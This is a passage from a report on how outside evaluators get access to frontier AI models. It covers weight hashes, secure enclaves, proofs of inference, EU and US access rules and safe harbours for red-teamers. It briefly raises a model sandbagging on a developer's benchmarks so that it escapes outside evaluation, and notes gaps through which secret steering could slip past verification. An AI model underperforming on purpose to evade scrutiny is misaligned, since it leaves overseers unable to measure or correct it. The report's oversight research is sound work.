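The developer could publish a hash of the exact weights in its system card. An enclave can compute the hash of the weights it loads and include it with the score, so readers can check that the tested model is the one the system card describes. Checking that customers get the same model would require the developer's ordinary servers to attest to the same hash. The cloud provider Tinfoil (2026) already offers something like this for the models it hosts, letting clients verify the weights on each request.

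If a developer stores the same model at lower numerical precision, however, the hash changes completely, even though the model's abilities may hardly change. The developer would have to publish a hash for each version it serves, along with some evidence that the versions perform alike. A hash of the weights also leaves out the system prompt, the classifiers and the amount of reasoning allowed, so a complete fingerprint has to cover those as well.

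Dangerous-capability tests have a further problem because the evaluator should test a helpful-only model, whose weights differ by design from those of the released model. A hash cannot show that the two models came from the same training run, or that the developer did not weaken the helpful-only one. Testing both models on harmless tasks can catch obvious damage, but the rest of the evidence has to come from training records.

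Attestation also works only on suitable hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that it doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips, and that it moves the evaluator's trust from the developer to the chip maker.

Researchers can also identify a model by fingerprinting its activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact summary of the activations with each reply, which a checker can use to detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. Song notes that such schemes work when the checker has the weights and the full context, which customers of a closed model never have. A government institute with its own protected copy could use them, but a developer that wouldn't share its weights for testing is unlikely to share them for checking.

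### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could show evaluators which model they are testing without trusted hardware or a copy of the weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights. For each reply, it can produce a zkSNARK, a short proof that those weights generated that text. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. A provider that swapped in another model could not produce a valid proof.

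Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion weights but uses only 16.15 billion of them for each token, according to *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival proof system. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Pogorelec gives most of the costs:

| Step | Cost on one H100 graphics chip |
|---|---|
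| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving replies | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra computing | 72 times the GPU time of normal use, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is much faster than the one previous proof for Llama 4 Maverick, which took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). The speed of 110 tokens per second comes from proving 24 requests together. Proving one at a time gives about 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), so a single full-length request takes about a minute.

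An overhead of 70 to 95 times is too high for proving every reply, but an evaluator only needs to prove a random sample. Suppose a provider secretly sends a fraction f of the evaluator's requests to a different model. If the evaluator asks for proofs of k replies, chosen at random after the replies have arrived, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 5% and k at 100, this is 99.4%. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 16 minutes to generate 100 full-length proofs, and checking them one after another would take about 28 minutes. That would be practical for an evaluator using a set of short biology questions.

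Cryptographic proofs of inference can't yet cover long agent tasks. FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, while the UK institute's standard cyber budget is 2.5 million tokens per attempt. *Sable* handles 4,096 tokens at once, but its proof at that length takes up 134.8 MiB. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than most earlier systems could handle, but calls its processor-based version computationally intensive. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues call the overhead of existing proof systems prohibitive and propose lighter checks.

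Song raises a more basic objection to FlashProve, which proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. On long texts, or when two next words are almost equally likely, the two versions can give different answers, and then an honest provider can't prove its own reply. A provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, if customers accepted its speed.

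Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, proves random samples of the computation as the provider ran it. It tolerates small deviations by design. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind a reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as many resources. This tolerance is sensible for catching a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but it would probably miss a developer that steers the model at a single layer, because steering changes only a tiny part of the computation. Steering is a serious worry for evaluators, since Anthropic once announced that it would secretly steer Claude Fable 5 on some requests. FlashProve, which proves every layer, should catch steering.

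Anthropic calls its work "intermediate progress". It checked its main security guarantees with Lean, a proof-checking language, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. A proof of inference also doesn't show how well evaluators drew out the model's capabilities or how good the test was. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees evaluators as one group of users, because they could confirm that they are testing the model the public gets.

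Developers have their own reason to pay for verifiable inference. The research organisation FAR.AI's page for *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the technique would also help them detect insiders who tamper with their models.

### What each method can support now

The table uses Charnock and colleagues' access levels. AL1 is queries to a model without safeguards, AL2 adds fine-tuning and token probabilities, and AL3 adds activations and gradients. The levels also require time and information, which none of these methods provides by itself.

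| Method | What the evaluator sees | What the developer sees | Model access it can support on large closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Answers and chosen internals | Prompts and requested operations | AL1 and most of AL2 now; AL3 once developers build the tools |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The tuned model's answers | Training data and prompts | The fine-tuning part of AL2 now |
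| Supervised room | Whatever the developer allows | Potentially everything the evaluator does | Up to AL3 now, for a few evaluators |
| Secure enclave | The agreed output | The approved code, but not the test | Question-and-answer tests, so far on a light model |
| Proof of inference | Which weights produced a reply | Which replies the evaluator checks | No access of its own; identity checks on short replies, so far on an open model |

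Model size is the main obstacle for enclaves. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 13 H100s for the weights alone, since each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could leak details of the model's design, and that evaluators and developers would also have to agree on who pays for the computing. An enclave could in principle run fine-tuning or compute gradients, because both are programs. But each extra operation gives the developer more code to review and the evaluator more ways to extract information.

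A developer can give an evaluator AL2 access today through one specially configured account, without moving the weights. For activations and gradients, a supervised room is the quickest option, but an enclave is better when the test itself has to stay secret.

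## Who decides what access is appropriate: laws, codes and agreements

Developers can already offer fine-tuning and models without safeguards, so what an evaluator gets depends mostly on what the rules require and what the developer will agree to. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign it, as Meta decided in 2025, must still obey the Act.

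### What signatories promise evaluators

A signatory promises to have qualified outsiders evaluate its model before release, with some exemptions. It also promises to give them "adequate" access, information, time and other resources:

| Subject | What the developer promises | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists" | Whether a developer that has no helpful-only model must make one |
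| Internals | Activations, gradients, raw token scores and chains of thought, "as appropriate" | Who judges what is appropriate |
| Fine-tuning | Not on the list of access, but named as a way to bring out a model's abilities | Whether outsiders may do the training themselves |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data and past results, as appropriate | How complete the past results must be |
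| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | How far a developer may go below 20 business days |

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a testing period that suits most risks and methods, so a shorter test, such as the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, is not automatically a breach.

Other parts of the Code give evaluators a good case for fine-tuning access. Signatories must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they worry about could, and outside evaluators work to the same standard. If customers can fine-tune a model, attackers could too, and an evaluator without that access can't match them.

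Developers also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. This promise protects secret test questions but conflicts with the live monitoring that Anthropic began to require for outside cyber tests after the break-ins of 2026. If the developer runs the monitor, the evaluator has to give permission first.

### Do the three access levels fit the Code?

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through "best practices", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods that go further. Charnock and colleagues tried to turn this definition into a checklist by matching AL1 (queries only) to best practices, AL2 (which adds fine-tuning) to the state of the art, and AL3 (which adds activations and gradients) to the more innovative methods.

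This would help evaluators who had only the commercial product name what was missing. But the levels fit the Code's wording only loosely. The glossary's first test is whether a measure suits its purpose, so a developer can't pick AL1 merely because other developers do.

The Code also requires more than AL1 for most of the models that outsiders have to test. Signatories must use evaluations and elicitation that are "at least state-of-the-art", which would mean AL2 under this reading. The Code's opening principles accept less advanced methods only where those methods can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, but many of those would be exempt from outside evaluation.

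AL3 is also an awkward fit. The Code lists activations and gradients, along with chains of thought, as part of adequate access, which suggests that the drafters didn't consider them unusual. Charnock and colleagues could reply that the list applies only "as appropriate", and that nobody had yet tried such access on a closed model when they wrote.

The standards also change over time, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. "Best practice" means what the developers of these models accept as best, so if they all gave evaluators very little access, that would be best practice. "The state of the art" is a better safeguard because it includes the forefront of research. It would therefore include experiments showing that fine-tuning recovers knowledge that prompts miss, even if no developer had acted on them.

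### When a developer may go without outsiders

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment or that came out before the Code. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on every relevant lightweight benchmark.

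The Code's requirement that a new model score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark matters because a single test can miss a real difference. Suppose the new model is truly 5 points better and both models score around 50% on a test of 100 questions. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the new model would still score no higher than the reference about 24% of the time. With four such tests, this would happen on all four only about 0.3% of the time. The Code also asks for a safety margin to cover measurement errors.

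A bigger weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks. If the new model underperforms on them because of poor prompting or sandbagging, the developer may wrongly conclude that no outsider needs to evaluate it.

The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is sensible while few organisations can do the work, but a developer has little reason to search hard if failing to find anyone makes it more cautious only in its written risk assessment.

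To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and be free to reach its own conclusions. The definition leaves unclear whether a fee, or free use of a model, counts as dependence. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and they asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

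### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Before then, developers could choose whether to give it access to new models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic was under pressure to give the Commission access to Claude Mythos, and that a Commission spokesman said it would secure access, if needed, once it had its enforcement powers.

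The European Commission can now demand information, require access to a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

The European Commission has a right to much more access than developers have agreed to give most outside evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for source code, weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for everything an employee can access, and may require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't see the tests. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation.

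The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That is a reasonable check, but most people with experience testing unreleased models got it by working with developers. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have had such contracts.

So far, the EU's reported steps have mostly been questions to companies. The AI Office prefers what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when those aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the US,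 Europe and Asia. The requests cover the access that developers offer to outside evaluators and protection against theft, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Staff numbers may limit how often the Commission tests models itself. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, according to their statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

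The European Commission hasn't yet settled what access embedded evaluators should get. In its *Call for participants*, published on November 27 for a workshop in January 2027, it asks what access and duration would be appropriate, when a developer may redact a report, and how the two sides should resolve disputes over scope. Apollo Research and OpenAI had a dispute over scope a few days later. The call also refers to the "current state of the art" in embedded evaluations. If the AI Office decides that embedded work is part of the state of the art, equating that standard with AL2 will be out of date.

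### AEF-1 and the American rules

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). This ties access to the claim being tested, which is a good principle because a test of safeguards needs less access than a test of abilities.

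AEF-1 doesn't specify which kinds of access are sufficient for which claims, and developers can ignore it. It is most useful when evaluators publish how their conditions compared with the standard, as Transluce has promised to do for its OpenAI pilot.

American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report how involved third-party evaluators were. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invents or exaggerates an outside test runs a legal risk.

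The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Outsiders would also have needed access to the model to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, which has no such requirement.

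At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 business days, close to the European figure, but the American number is a maximum. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge what access the government gets or how well it tests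 the models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Audits of a company's controls would not replace tests of its models.

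### Who gets what

The rules and agreements give very different access to different groups:

| Group | Basis for access | What it can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and its appointed experts | Law | Up to everything an employee can reach, including weights | Few staff; access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
| UK and US government institutes | Mostly voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, sometimes with reduced refusals | The developer can decline, though the US government has other ways to press |
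| Contracted evaluators | Agreement with the developer | Anything from an API to a desk inside the company | Short periods; the developer's rights over publication |
| Academics and other approved researchers | The EU Code, after release | The released model, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The developer sets the selection criteria |
| Everyone else | Terms of service | The public product, or open weights | Refusals, rate limits and account bans |

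The organizations with the legal right to deep access are mostly not the ones with the skill to use it. The UK AI Security Institute has no AI law to enforce, yet it has tested far more models than most regulators could. The AI Office can demand model weights but has had this power for only four months.

The fourth group may gain the most from the Code. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. A developer can provide this access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by releasing the weights. Models similar to ones already judged safe are exempt, and developers may be stricter about who gets the least guarded version. This is the nearest thing to a right of access for a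 university team, but a developer could admit only a few evaluators without clearly breaking its promise.

### Protection for researchers nobody invited

A researcher who tests a public model for dangerous abilities often has to break the terms of service, because the test involves asking for things the terms forbid. The company can close the researcher's account and, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers commit to two protections for good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued by the developer, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts.

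The main objection is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested either having universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, so that developers don't choose their own critics, or letting researchers appeal bans through a transparent process. Vetting works better for dangerous biology, where a model's answer can do harm before anyone reviews an appeal, but appeals are fairer to researchers without institutional support.

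The idea comes from computer security, where companies commonly promise not to pursue people who report flaws responsibly. At a workshop on outside evaluation, the security lawyer Amit Elazari saw success in that field but, as Appel reports, "not enough focus on creating the protections" that AI evaluators need. To show why this matters, Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes another speaker, Rumman Chowdhury, criticising the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

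Developers have adopted part of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, extended its protection for security research to some model-safety research. Signatories of the European Commission's Code go further and promise no legal or technical retaliation (the latter presumably includes closing an account) against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

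The promise covers evaluators who receive access under the Code. It doesn't clearly cover someone who signs up as an ordinary customer and starts testing, the person Longpre and colleagues most wanted to protect. A complete safe harbour would stop a ban from cutting that person's study short, but they would still be testing the public product with all its classifiers on.

### Should access rise with the estimated risk?

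Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators deeper access to models that pose more risk. The Code similarly calls for proportionate scrutiny. Deep access takes resources to provide and adds security risks, so a developer has good reason not to provide it for every minor update.

Someone has to estimate a model's risk before deciding how much access to give outside evaluators. If a developer tests a model poorly, it will get a low score, call the model low-risk and offer outsiders only shallow access. They may then miss the same dangerous ability the developer missed, leaving the error uncorrected.

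Giving deep tests only to models that ordinary tests flag can be badly misleading. Suppose developers release 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous ability. Ordinary tests flag six of the ten and no harmless models, while deep tests are always right. If only the flagged models get deep tests, all six will prove dangerous. The ordinary tests will appear to have made no mistakes, and nobody will learn about the other four dangerous models.

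A regulator could break the circle by deep-testing a random sample of the cleared models. Testing 19 of the 94 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the four, and finding one would show that the ordinary tests miss things. A single developer releases too few models for this to work quickly, so the sample would have to be drawn from the whole industry.

Access could also depend on facts other than capability test results. Signatories already set trigger points for their own lighter tests, based on factors such as elapsed time, computing power used in training, and how many people can use the model. A rule that gave outsiders deep access after a large increase in training compute would still apply if every capability score were low. But it would miss improvements that need little extra computing, such as a better scaffold.

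Putting the burden of proof on the developer would also help, because a weak test then couldn't justify lighter treatment of a model. Cen and Alur describe this option for audits in general. The Code's rule on less advanced methods partly follows this approach, but the developer judges whether such a method has ruled out the risk, at least until the AI Office asks to see the reasoning.

Defenders of scaled access can answer that the circularity isn't equally serious at every level. If a model fails an easy "rule out" test by a wide margin with its safeguards off, deeper access is unlikely to change the conclusion. This reply is strong for weak models but much less convincing for a model that passes the test.

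Risk may also be the wrong basis for deciding how much access evaluators get. When a developer already treats a model as dangerous and protects it accordingly, further capability testing may not change any decision, although outsiders should still test the safeguards. When a model scores just below the threshold, a little more elicitation could change the developer's conclusion. Deep access for measuring capability is most useful in these close cases, which outsiders can identify only if the developer publishes its threshold.
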